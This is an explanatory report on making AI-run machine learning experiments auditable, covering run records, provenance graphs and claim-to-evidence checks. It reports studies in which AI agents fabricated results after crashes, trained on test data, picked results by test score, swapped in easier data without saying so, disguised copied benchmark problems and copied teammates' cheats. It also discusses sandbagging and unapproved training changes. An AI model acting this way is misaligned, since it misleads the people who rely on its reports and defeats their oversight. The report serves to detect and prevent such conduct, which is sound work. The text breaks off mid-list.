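# Making AI-run machine learning experiments auditable by human reviewers

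## What does it mean to audit an AI-run experiment?

Machine learning research is largely experimental. A researcher changes one thing about how a model learns, such as its training data, then trains the model and compares its test score with that of a model trained without the change. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI agents, which are language models that can write and execute code and act on the results, now do much of it, and some of their experiments shape how a company trains its next model. In an audit of such an experiment, someone who took no part in it examines whether the agent did what its report describes and stayed within what people had authorised.

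A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of a research project without a human directing each one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, applies the term to any system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage.

### How much of the research agents now do

Some of the most detailed public figures on AI's role in AI research come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed regular measures of how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Aditya Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says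 Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 put the February share below 1% in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

"Led" here means level 4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Its paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* broke the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated the automation of each from 0 to 5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) explains that at level 3, the AI does a meaningful share of a task under close human guidance. At level 4, a person gives a broad instruction and monitors while the AI does most of the work. More than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, full autonomy.

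The 26% figure is imprecise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind of task gets done, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels, so Anthropic's models were assessing work done by its own models. The figure also includes engineering, not just experiments. Still, the problem for reviewers is volume, and an error of ten points either way would not change that. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. According to IT之家, automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a further look, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

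### One experiment, from question to report

Suppose a company wants to know whether a data filter, a program that discards low-quality text before training, improves a language model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It gives the question to a research agent. The agent makes 40 runs of 8 GPU-hours each, for a total of 320 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor). It reports that the filter raised test accuracy from 61.0% to 63.0%.

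A run is one execution of a training or evaluation job with fixed code, data, settings and seed. The seed is a number that determines the run's random choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. In this study, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so two runs that differ only in seed can easily score a point apart.

People choose the research question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour at that company, in which agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on, which ideas and findings deserve a follow-up, and whether a system should be scaled up, paused or released. But a question such as "does the filter improve the model?" doesn't specify the test, the baseline or the number of runs. Those choices are part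 of the design, and an agent working at level 4 may make all of them alone. Some laboratories would ask for preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis, the metric and the analysis before anyone knows the results. That record belongs in an experiment registry, a list of every experiment planned or run, including failures, that is kept outside the agent's control. Without a registry, nothing stops the agent from choosing the design after it has seen some scores.

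The next things to audit are the code and data. The agent writes the filter, the training script and quite possibly the evaluation script, and it chooses how strict the filter should be. If it tries five thresholds and keeps the one with the best test score, it has caused data leakage, even though every line of code may look correct. Data leakage means that information from the test set has reached training or model selection, which inflates the score.

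The agent then trains the model. It sets the learning rate (how large a correction the model makes at each step), launches the jobs and restarts the ones that crash. As the model trains, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at that point, often with the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights). The agent may decide which checkpoints to keep, which to delete and which to resume from. Suppose run 23 crashes and the agent restarts it from a checkpoint saved in run 17. The final model then depends on training from run 17, which run 23's settings don't show. To recover this history, a reviewer needs the checkpoint lineage, the chain from a checkpoint back through its parent checkpoints, data and code.

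Evaluation involves more choices than outsiders tend to expect. The agent has to decide whether to score the last checkpoint or the best one, how to word the test questions, and what counts as a correct answer when the model's reply is badly formatted.

The AI then has to reduce the 40 runs to two numbers. The sentence in the report would read the same whether 61.0% and 63.0% were averages over twenty runs each, or 61.0% was a typical unfiltered run and 63.0% the best filtered one.

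The agent also writes the report, and often a second AI reviews the draft. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this review is weak because the reviewer often works from the same trace as the writer (the step-by-step log of an agent's messages, tool calls and their outputs). The reviewer can therefore confirm that the draft agrees with the trace and still miss a mistake in the plan that both agents took for granted. People then decide whether the filter goes into the next model, but the agent made almost all the choices that their decision depends on.

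### Reproduction, replication and audit

People use these words loosely, and even researchers swap "reproduction" and "replication." In this report, reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the same code and data. Replication means testing the same claim with a new implementation or new data. For example, another team might write its own filter from the description and train a different model.

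Reproducing an experiment now takes much less human labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce the reported results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. So if the filter study comes with its code, data and seeds, another agent can probably rerun it.

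Rerunning the code would not reveal whether the agent picked its luckiest seed, because the same code with the same seed should give 63.0% again, or very nearly. Replication is better at exposing luck, but it tests the claim about filters, not how the original study was conducted. The filter might work, and the result might replicate well, even if the agent made an unapproved change to training.

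An audit examines the original work to establish what the agent did, in what order and with whose permission. It relies on provenance, the record of which inputs, code, settings and actions produced a result. If the reviewer has reason to doubt that record, it helps to have an attestation, a signed statement that a particular file came from a particular process. Ding and colleagues found that this kind of material is much scarcer than code. Of the 24 working systems in their sample, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample covers public systems, a few of them from neighbouring sciences, so it doesn't show what companies keep internally.

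### Shortcuts, sandbagging and unapproved changes

A shortcut is a way of getting a good score or a finished report without doing the task as intended. One example is tuning the filter's threshold on the test set. Another is giving the filtered runs a carefully chosen learning rate while leaving the unfiltered runs with a poor one. Agents have taken many kinds of shortcuts in practice, and the result is misleading whether or not the agent intended it to be. A reviewer who can see every step has a fair chance of finding the one that departs from the task.

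Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. Suppose the earlier example were reversed, so that the agent gives the *filtered* runs the poor learning rate, finds no gain, and the company drops a filter that would have worked. An inexperienced researcher could do the same by mistake, and the code, logs and scores could be identical. The definition includes intent because only intent separates the two cases. If the poor learning rate was a mistake, the experiment can be rerun with a better one. If it was deliberate, the reviewer also has reason to doubt every other negative result the agent has produced and any estimate of its abilities that assumed it was trying. The reviewer therefore has to look beyond the code, logs and scores, at how well the agent does on comparable tasks and at any reasoning it left in the trace.

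An unapproved training change is a difference between the training that people authorised and the training that ran. For example, the company might have approved only the filter, but the filtered runs also trained for 10% longer. The agent may have done this to raise the score or because it misread a setting, or a software update may have changed a default without the agent's involvement. Whatever the cause, the resulting model is not the one people agreed to, and anything they believed about it because of the approval no longer holds. Reviewers can detect the change by comparing the approved specification with a reliable account of what ran, without knowing the agent's motive. Motive matters later, when someone has to decide what to do about the agent.

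The categories overlap. An agent that gives one side of a comparison ten per cent more training has made an unapproved change. If it then falsely attributes the gain to the filter, it has also taken a shortcut.

### What checking should cost

With enough time, an expert could take almost any experiment apart. Rasheed and colleagues therefore define auditability by cost. A research agent is auditable, on their definition, if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them:

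E_verify ≪ E_generate

In an audit, reviewers may use only the agent's outputs, the sources it cites and a structured provenance graph, which links each claim to the evidence and reasoning behind it. This definition excludes any system whose reviewers must rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs by hand. The paper proposes measuring the effort as the average number of minutes a domain expert needs to verify each claim in a sample.

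The motivating case is The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. It presented a method as more efficient, although its own measurements showed that the method used more computing resources. Independent evaluators found the contradiction only after spending hours with the code and logs, an effort that Rasheed and colleagues compare to redoing the research.

The inequality is a good test, but the ban on reruns is harder to defend for machine learning experiments. The paper deals mostly with agents that read and synthesise literature, and it does not really argue for the ban in this setting. It objects to rerunning because the language model's choices may differ the second time. That is true of rerunning the *agent*, but a reviewer can repeat a training job with fixed code, data and seed without involving the agent. Repeating all 40 runs of the filter study would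 take another 320 GPU-hours and plainly fail the test. Repeating one filtered and one unfiltered run would take 16 GPU-hours, or 5% of the original compute. That satisfies the inequality well, although the definition, read literally, forbids it.

In a literature review, the evidence for a claim is a passage that the reviewer can open and read, but in a training experiment it is usually a log file that the agent may have been able to edit. A short path from claim to evidence is therefore only as reliable as that file. The definition also covers only the correctness of claims, so every sentence in the filter report could be true even if the training included something that nobody approved.

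The target also changes over time. If agents become ten times cheaper to run, E_generate falls, and a review that cost a modest fraction of the original experiment last year may cost more than the experiment this year. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect a similar shift across science, with testing ideas becoming the bottleneck as generating them becomes nearly free.

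### What a reviewer would ask about the filter study

The agent's two accuracy figures leave nearly everything of interest open. A reviewer would want to know at least the following.

- What exactly did people approve, and does the training that ran match it?
- Did the agent fix the test, the baseline and the number of runs before it saw any scores?
- How do the 40 runs divide between filtered and unfiltered, and did the agent start others that crashed or that it left out?
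- Are 61.0% and 63.0% averages or single runs? If they are single runs, how did the agent choose them?
- How many seeds stand behind each figure, given a spread of 0.8 points between seeds?
- Did both sides of the comparison get the same amount of training and the same care over settings?
- Did the test questions influence the filter, its threshold or the choice of checkpoint?
- Which checkpoint produced each score, and what is its lineage?
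- Could the agent have changed the logs after the fact?
- If the agent had reported no improvement, what grounds would anyone have had for believing that it had tried?

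## What goes wrong when AI agents run experiments?

AI agents running machine learning experiments have swapped in easier data without mentioning it, trained models on test questions, and reported results from runs that never worked. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, where the researchers knew beforehand what an honest result would look like.

### Choosing what to report

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the successor to Sakana's original system. Both take a research task and produce a finished paper. The researchers looked for four failures: favouring easy benchmarks (standard test sets), letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

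An AI system might do well on a well-known benchmark only because its language model had seen the answers in training, so Luo and colleagues invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule decides whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI system has to build a model that predicts the labels. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they could set the difficulty and corrupt the labels by a known amount.

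The most serious finding was that test scores influenced which experiments the systems selected. Researchers normally compare versions of a model on validation data, which is set aside for that purpose, and leave the test set until the end. For each of 20 projects, the team took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and had each system's selection mechanism choose one. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A mechanism that ignored test scores would have kept choosing as before. Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and in 49.0% of trials it chose the candidate with the worst training and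 validation scores, which it had never done before the reversal.

Both systems therefore used test scores to decide what to report. Tuning the data filter's threshold on the test set is the same mistake. The more candidates a system tries, the more the winning score is due to luck. The people who built these systems are partly to blame, because they gave the selection step access to the test scores.

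List order and previous scores also influenced which benchmarks the agents chose. Luo and colleagues gave agents a shuffled list of 20 datasets with meaningless code names and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82.4% of the 945 runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly across five levels of difficulty when the prompt left out previous scores. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, the easiest level's share of its choices rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

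In the metric test, Luo and colleagues supplied two equally defensible measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one of them gave worse scores. When the prompt listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs, substituting others such as training loss. The researchers found no sign that either system picked metrics to make its results look better. The choices were arbitrary, but they can still mislead a reader who assumes there was a reason for them.

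### Stopping at an easier target

To test for leakage, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A model can't predict random flips, so without using the test labels it should score at most about 80% or 70%. A score far above that would suggest leakage. Neither system used the test labels in any of its 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded these limits in five runs, with a perfect score in three, but it had been working on a subset of the data or on data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory made a similar substitution in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it.

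Ding and colleagues describe this pattern as self-stopping at a weaker target. The agent completes an easier version of the task, gets a real number and declares the work finished. Releasing the code isn't enough to rule this out, because the code did produce the number. A reviewer needs the metric, data split and success threshold to be specified before the run. In the filter study, the agent might score its models on a tenth of the test questions because the full evaluation is slow. Its 63.0% would then be a real score, but on a smaller test that nobody had specified.

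Luo and colleagues warn against generalising from two systems, both of which are now old. Their detailed findings may not hold for current agents, although newer agents have done badly on related tests.

### Reporting a number that no run produced

Fabrication is worse than substitution because there is no result behind the number. The best-known figure comes from *MLR-Bench* by Chen, Xiong and colleagues (NeurIPS, 2025), who compiled 201 open-ended research tasks from workshop topics at three leading machine learning conferences. To assess experiments, they picked ten tasks by hand and gave them to Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results rested on synthesised or placeholder data.

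The paper's often-repeated 80% comes from this sample of ten, though it is easy to misread as a share of all 201 tasks. Because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94% and the model is several generations old, the figure is close to useless as an estimate of how often today's agents fabricate results.

The execution logs showed that the agent fabricated results when the code crashed or a software dependency failed to install. Instead of reporting the failure, it wrote a script to simulate plausible results and moved on to the write-up, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate. Some human reviewers caught the problem because the numbers made no sense. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. That check catches only careless fabrication, and would have missed an invented score of 0.5. The AI judge, which could also read the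 code and logs, found more cases than the human reviewers did.

Ding and colleagues add a variant in which an agent that is supposed to reproduce a paper's result copies the number from the paper. Their remedy is a seeded execution trace, a logged run with a fixed seed and an output file that a reviewer can compare with the report. If 63.0% appears in none of the output files from the filter study's 40 runs and can't be calculated from them, the agent needs to explain where the number came from.

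### How often newer agents cheat

Researchers have also measured cheating on work closer to what AI companies do. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to raise a small model's score on a given benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test data, altering the evaluation code, or submitting a different model.

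An AI judge audited the code and data from each run. In an extended round of testing, it raised 23 flags for contamination across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, or 14%. Kimi K2.5 gave up on its failed training and submitted a finished model that the developer had already released. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more, since Opus 4.6 also had the best overall score. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, less than two points behind, and had no flags.

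*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates in three small prediction tasks with planted, optional shortcuts. In one, rows from the same source, such as a single user, appear in both the training data and the public test set, so the agent can look up that user's average instead of learning the general pattern. In another, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are random, so the honest conclusion is that there is nothing to learn. A score that depends on the shortcuts drops sharply on a hidden test set that lacks them.

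Across seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that raise a score. The rate was 82.5% on the shared-source task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, though Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in many of its runs.

Some of these cases may not be cheating, because the judges' instructions also counted ordinary optimisation that happened to end in a solution that failed on the hidden data. Looking up a user's past average is a legitimate technique if the same users will return, and the basic prompt didn't say that they wouldn't. The headline figure therefore combines rule-breaking with what may be a fair reading of a vague goal. The runs whose prompt warned against leakage, duplicates and shared sources are harder to excuse, and their rate was still 54.0%,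 compared with 60.2% without the warning.

The same team also found conditions under which agents behaved well. They ran five agents on autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model by following a strict experimental routine. None of the agents clearly cheated, even when the team set unattainable targets or told them that a funding demonstration depended on the results. In another small trial, cheating fell from two of three runs to none of three when agents were told to log every experiment. But BAITBENCH required logging throughout, and agents still exploited the shortcut in most runs. Logs may help a reviewer find a shortcut afterwards, but it would be unwise to rely on them to prevent one.

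The newest models do far better on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

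These scenarios involve ordinary tasks, not machine learning research. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent asked to free some disk space deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report it. The low rates may therefore reflect better models, weaker temptations or both. Even a low rate matters at scale. If 4.1% of the roughly 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time were cheating, that would be about 1,200 agents, and people there read very few of the transcripts.

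Agents that work in teams can also learn shortcuts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were given a new task and an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

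A shared log of experiments helps the reviewer, but later agents can also learn from it how to cheat. If several agents in a team have read the same log and report the same gain, their agreement is only weak evidence that the gain is real.

### Graders with the same blind spots

Most of these rates depend on AI judges, which can be subject to the survey's third pattern, grader capture. Ding and colleagues use the term for an automated grader that misses the same problems the agent missed and so passes bad work. One cause is that language models tend to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and their own text is especially predictable. An agent that revises its paper until a similar model approves may raise the score without improving the experiment.

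In MLR-Bench, one judge may have favoured its own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had done the experiments, was also one of the two judges, and it gave them significantly higher scores than the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude could also be more lenient in general, and the comparison doesn't separate that from favouritism. Prasad and colleagues did separate the two, by checking whether each of their judges was more lenient towards its own model family than its general strictness would predict, and found no significant effect. When they used GLM-5.2, a judge from an unrelated family, the measured reward hacking rate was 59.5%, close to the original 57.1%.

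That is evidence against favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a blind spot that all the models share. BAITBENCH is partly protected because its judges could see each solution's score on the hidden test set, which doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Ding and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, written by people, hidden from the agent and applied to papers published after the model's training data ends.

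### Error, corner-cutting and intent

Errors, corner-cutting and intent to deceive can all produce the same inflated number. An agent makes an error when it departs from the task without realising it. It cuts corners when it knows it has departed from the task but carries on, to finish the job or raise the score. It intends to deceive when it also tries to mislead whoever reads the result.

The incidents that Rank and colleagues report cover most of this range. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test questions of a benchmark called BFCL. This looks like an error, because the benchmark's publisher had stored the questions under the label "train". On another task, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that the rules forbade using OpenAI's API (its online model service) to generate training data. It used the API for this anyway some hours later, after several failed attempts.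 Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model, which would make this closer to forgetting than to defiance.

MiniMax M2.5 loaded the test questions from the GPQA benchmark and wrote in a code comment that it was repeating them in order to overfit, so it evidently knew what it was doing and made little effort to hide it. The most suspicious case is Claude Opus 4.6, which copied problems from a coding benchmark and added "_custom" to the function names but didn't change the logic or test cases. Rank and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hide the copying. They may be right, but an agent that mistakenly thought renaming a function made it a new problem would have produced the same file.

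Statements in an agent's trace are limited evidence of whether it knowingly cut corners. In BAITBENCH, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. But "awareness" included describing the shortcut as a successful strategy, which DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 77.9% of its cases, while questioning the shortcut's validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% and submitted the solution anyway, which is much better evidence of knowing corner-cutting. If an agent wrote nothing about the shortcut, it may not have recognized it, or it may have recognized it without saying so.

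Testing an agent under varied conditions can reveal more than a single trace. Luo and colleagues varied both the order of the metrics and which one looked better, and found that Agent Laboratory's choices followed the order. This allowed them to argue that the agent was not deliberately misusing metrics. A reviewer with one finished study can't make this comparison, but might be able to by rerunning the agent under altered conditions. Another limitation is that nearly all the tests check only for results that are too good, so an agent that deliberately did badly would pass them.

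### Records that would expose each failure

The records below for early stopping, fabrication and captured graders follow Ding and colleagues. I inferred the others from how each failure works and how researchers detected it.

| Failure | Where researchers observed it | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing results by test score | Luo and colleagues | A full list of runs with all their scores, and a log of each time the agent or its selection step read a test score |
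| Picking an easy benchmark or an arbitrary metric | Luo and colleagues | The options considered and the reasons for the choice, recorded before any results |
| Stopping at an easier target, such as a subset of the data | Luo and colleagues | A specification fixed before the run, to compare with a log of the data the run loaded |
| Reporting a number that no run produced | Chen and colleagues | A seeded execution trace that links the number to an output file |
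| Training on test data | Rank and colleagues | The training files and their origins, checked for overlap with the test set |
| Exploiting a flaw in the public test set | Prasad and colleagues | The submitted solution's score on a hidden test set without the flaw |
| Submitting a different model | Rank and colleagues | The checkpoint's lineage back to the authorised starting model |
| Using a forbidden service | Rank and colleagues | A log of outside connections that the agent cannot edit |
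| Copying a teammate's cheat | Vaid | A log of what each agent had read before it acted |
| Passing a grader with the same blind spots | Possibly Chen and colleagues | Results from hidden checks that people wrote |

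## What must be recorded for a reviewer to reconstruct a run?

To reconstruct a run, a reviewer needs a record of everything that could have changed its result. For an ordinary training job, that means the code, settings, data, software, hardware and seed, along with the scores and files the job produced. If a research agent ran the job, the record must also cover what the agent read, did and chose, and what people had approved.

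### The layers of a run record

To reconstruct run 23 of the filter study, which the agent restarted from a checkpoint of run 17 after a crash, a reviewer needs the exact code that ran. That code is probably in Git, which gives each saved version of a project, called a commit, its own identifier. The reviewer can use the identifier to find the code, provided the agent committed its edits before launching the run. If the agent changed the training script and launched the run without committing, the record must also include the uncommitted changes.

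The configuration holds the values that vary between runs, such as the learning rate, the length of training and a filter's threshold. Some of these are software defaults the agent never set, so the record should hold the values the program actually used.

The record must include a hash of each data file as well as its name, because the agent can write new contents to the same file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes when the contents change. The record for run 23 needs hashes for the original text, the filtered text and the test set.

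The code also depends on libraries that other people keep updating. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own AI research assistant, cites a study in which researchers successfully installed the listed software for 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code with its results). Only 1,203 ran without an error and 879 reproduced the original result. The most common cause of failure was a library that was missing or wouldn't load. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests AI models on research tasks, avoids much of this problem by starting every trial from the same container image, a frozen copy of the software environment.

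The record should include the hardware as well as the seed. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, warns that some GPU operations vary even with a fixed seed, and that results can differ with the GPU model, library versions and number of processes.

The record must also include the metrics and output files. A score of 63.0 is of little use unless the record identifies the checkpoint and test set that produced it. If the evaluation saved the model's answer to every question, a reviewer can recompute the accuracy without a GPU.

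The agent's activity is the newest layer and the one teams are most likely to neglect. Ding and colleagues call prompts and context "the unlogged variable". *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a logging system that saves the complete text sent to the model before each call, every tool call, and every change to the files in the agent's workspace. It also saves the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, since a provider can change the model behind a name.

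Reviewers need a log of the agent's complete context because instructions can drop out of it during a long session. When a PostTrainBench agent used a forbidden service, such a log would have shown whether the rule was still in its context.

Finally, a reviewer has to be able to find the decisions. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) argues for keeping a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI shaped. In the filter study, an entry might list the thresholds the agent considered, the scores it had seen by then, and the threshold it chose. A reviewer could read a page of these entries far more quickly than the trace, but would still need the trace to check them.

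### What experiment trackers capture

Many teams already keep part of this record with an experiment tracker, software that collects settings, scores and files from each run so people can compare them. MLflow, a widely used tracker, records parameters, code versions, metrics, start and end times, and output files. It can also link a score to a specific checkpoint and dataset. Its main competitor, Weights & Biases, automatically collects console output and readings such as GPU use, according to its documentation.

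The training script must supply most of the remaining information by sending its settings and scores to the tracker and explicitly logging the datasets. According to W&B's documentation, the tracker saves the commit, uncommitted changes and library versions only after someone turns on code saving. According to the Kempner Institute guide, the tracker records the commit automatically and needs that setting only to save a copy of the code. A team that relies on either account should check what the tracker saved in a finished run.

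In the filter study the agent writes the training script, so it largely decides what the tracker receives. The logging command accepts any number, whether it came from an evaluation or the agent typed it into the script. Scores from real evaluations can also mislead. By default, W&B summarises each run by the last value logged for a metric, but a script can make it use the best value instead. If only the filtered runs did this, the table would compare their best checkpoints with the unfiltered runs' last ones.

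A tracker also has no record of a run that never contacted it. Wong (2026) addressed this in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* by taking record-keeping away from the agent. A language model proposes one change to an experiment, and a worker program applies it and trains the model. A separate control program checks that the change touches only permitted files, reads the score, decides whether to keep the change, and adds one entry to a log. The entry includes the proposal and its stated rationale, the code change with its hash, the score, the decision, and the type of any failure.

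The control program also writes a marker file before each run and deletes it when the run's log entry is complete. If everything crashes mid-run, the marker remains, and no new run can begin until the failed one is logged.

Wong ran 1,445 trials on six machine learning tasks. In a comparison covering 50 of those trials, a loop that logged only successes would have left no record of 43. In another experiment all 120 trials failed, so a success-only log would have been empty, as if nobody had run the experiment. Success-only logging is a weak baseline, since an ordinary tracker can open its record at the start of a run and keep some trace of a crash. But that tracker would still have no record of the proposals that Wong's control program rejected before training began.

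The entries were complete in every trial, but this is weak evidence that the record was useful, because the program cannot close a trial without an entry. Better evidence is that the record's hashes revealed a failed reset, after which Wong reran the affected experiments.

A company can get some of the same benefit by launching every job through a single system. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer of these language models keeps the inputs and settings of every run as code in one repository. To launch a job, a researcher registers its configuration, and the system assigns a unique ID and tracks the dependencies among data and outputs. The developer's AI agents, which design and run experiments, launch jobs through the same system.

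### Provenance as a graph

Even complete records can be hard to follow, because the reviewer has to work out which file led to which. PROV, a 2013 standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a common way to record these connections. Its data model, *PROV-DM*, has three basic kinds of node: entities, such as datasets, checkpoints and reports; activities, such as training runs; and agents, which are the people, organisations or software responsible for activities.

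Labelled links join the nodes. A training run *used* a dataset, a checkpoint *was generated by* the training run, and the run *was associated with* an agent, which may have *acted on behalf of* another agent. Anyone can trace a file's history by following the links backwards from it.

PROV predates language model agents and has no specific place for a prompt. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to add one. It represents an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool use and language model call as an activity. Each model call links to its prompt, its response, and the model's name and settings. Each tool use links to the model calls that informed it, so a training job and the model response that led the agent to launch it are in the same graph.

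Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a metal 3D printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI agent chooses the control settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. A reviewer can use the graph to trace a bad decision back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, and forward to the layers it affected. Tracing forward would also be valuable in machine learning. If the filtered text turned out to contain test questions, a reviewer could list every checkpoint and score that depended on it. The evaluation was preliminary. It showed that the graph can answer such queries, but did not test whether people find more errors with it.

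### Following the 63.0%

Suppose that 63.0% is the score of run 23 alone. A reviewer would follow the graph like this:

1. **Claim.** The sentence in the report links to one value in run 23's metric file.
2. **Metric file.** An evaluation job generated the file, using run 23's final checkpoint, a particular version of the test set, and the evaluation script at a particular commit.
3. **Checkpoint.** Run 23 generated the checkpoint, using the filtered text, a configuration, and the checkpoint from run 17.
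4. **Data.** The filter generated the filtered text from the original text at a certain threshold. The threshold links to the model call in which the agent chose it, and so to everything the model had in its context at that moment.
5. **Approval.** The agent acted on behalf of a named person, who had approved a particular version of the experiment's specification.

Most of what a reviewer wants to check is on this path. Test scores in the context at step 4 would mean data leakage. If the specification allows 20,000 training steps and the configuration at step 3 has 22,000, someone changed the training without approval. The reviewer also has reason to check whether run 17, which is linked here, had the same settings.

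But the path includes only what the 63.0% depended on, so nearly all of the other runs are missing from it. If the agent picked run 23 for its high score, the path would look the same as if run 23 had been the only filtered run. To expose the selection, the graph needs a node for the choice, linked to all the scores the agent chose from. Otherwise the reviewer has to compare the graph with a complete list of runs, such as Wong's log.

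### Tying claims to evidence

PROV and experiment trackers record what ran. Rasheed and colleagues distinguish this from recording why a claim is justified. In one of their examples, The AI Scientist planned to run cross-validation, which splits the data into *k* parts and holds out each in turn, with several values of *k*. After some revisions the code effectively tested only one value, but the paper still described the broader test. A standard provenance graph could have accounted for every file in that project, and the incorrect description could still have gone unnoticed. Rasheed and colleagues therefore ask both whether each claim links to evidence and whether the evidence supports it.

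Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a format for such links in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. Each claim in a report gets its own record and identifier, as datasets and code do. An "evidence binding" links the claim to an exact location in a source and stores the value found there. A checker then attaches a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted". In one example, a draft reports 87.4 where the metrics file has 84.7, and the checker marks the claim as failed. If the agent later corrects the sentence, the old claim and its verdict stay in the log.

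A reviewer could then search for every claim in the final report that lacks evidence, instead of reading thousands of model calls. The format also logs the candidates that the agent rejected, which addresses the problem of missing runs in the filter study. The design is sensible but still a proposal. Yin and colleagues suggest timing reviewers with and without the records, and say that the format is useful only if it reduces the reviewers' work.

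*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a working system, and compares it with others. XCIENTIST reviews the literature, proposes a method, tests it and writes a report. Before each stage of an experiment, it draws up a contract specifying the required implementation, comparisons and output files. A separate validator checks the files rather than accepting a written statement that the work is finished.

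Wang and colleagues define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the evidence it gives. They look for it in three places:

- **From evidence to idea.** An agent might cite a paper on small models as proof that filtering helps models of any size.
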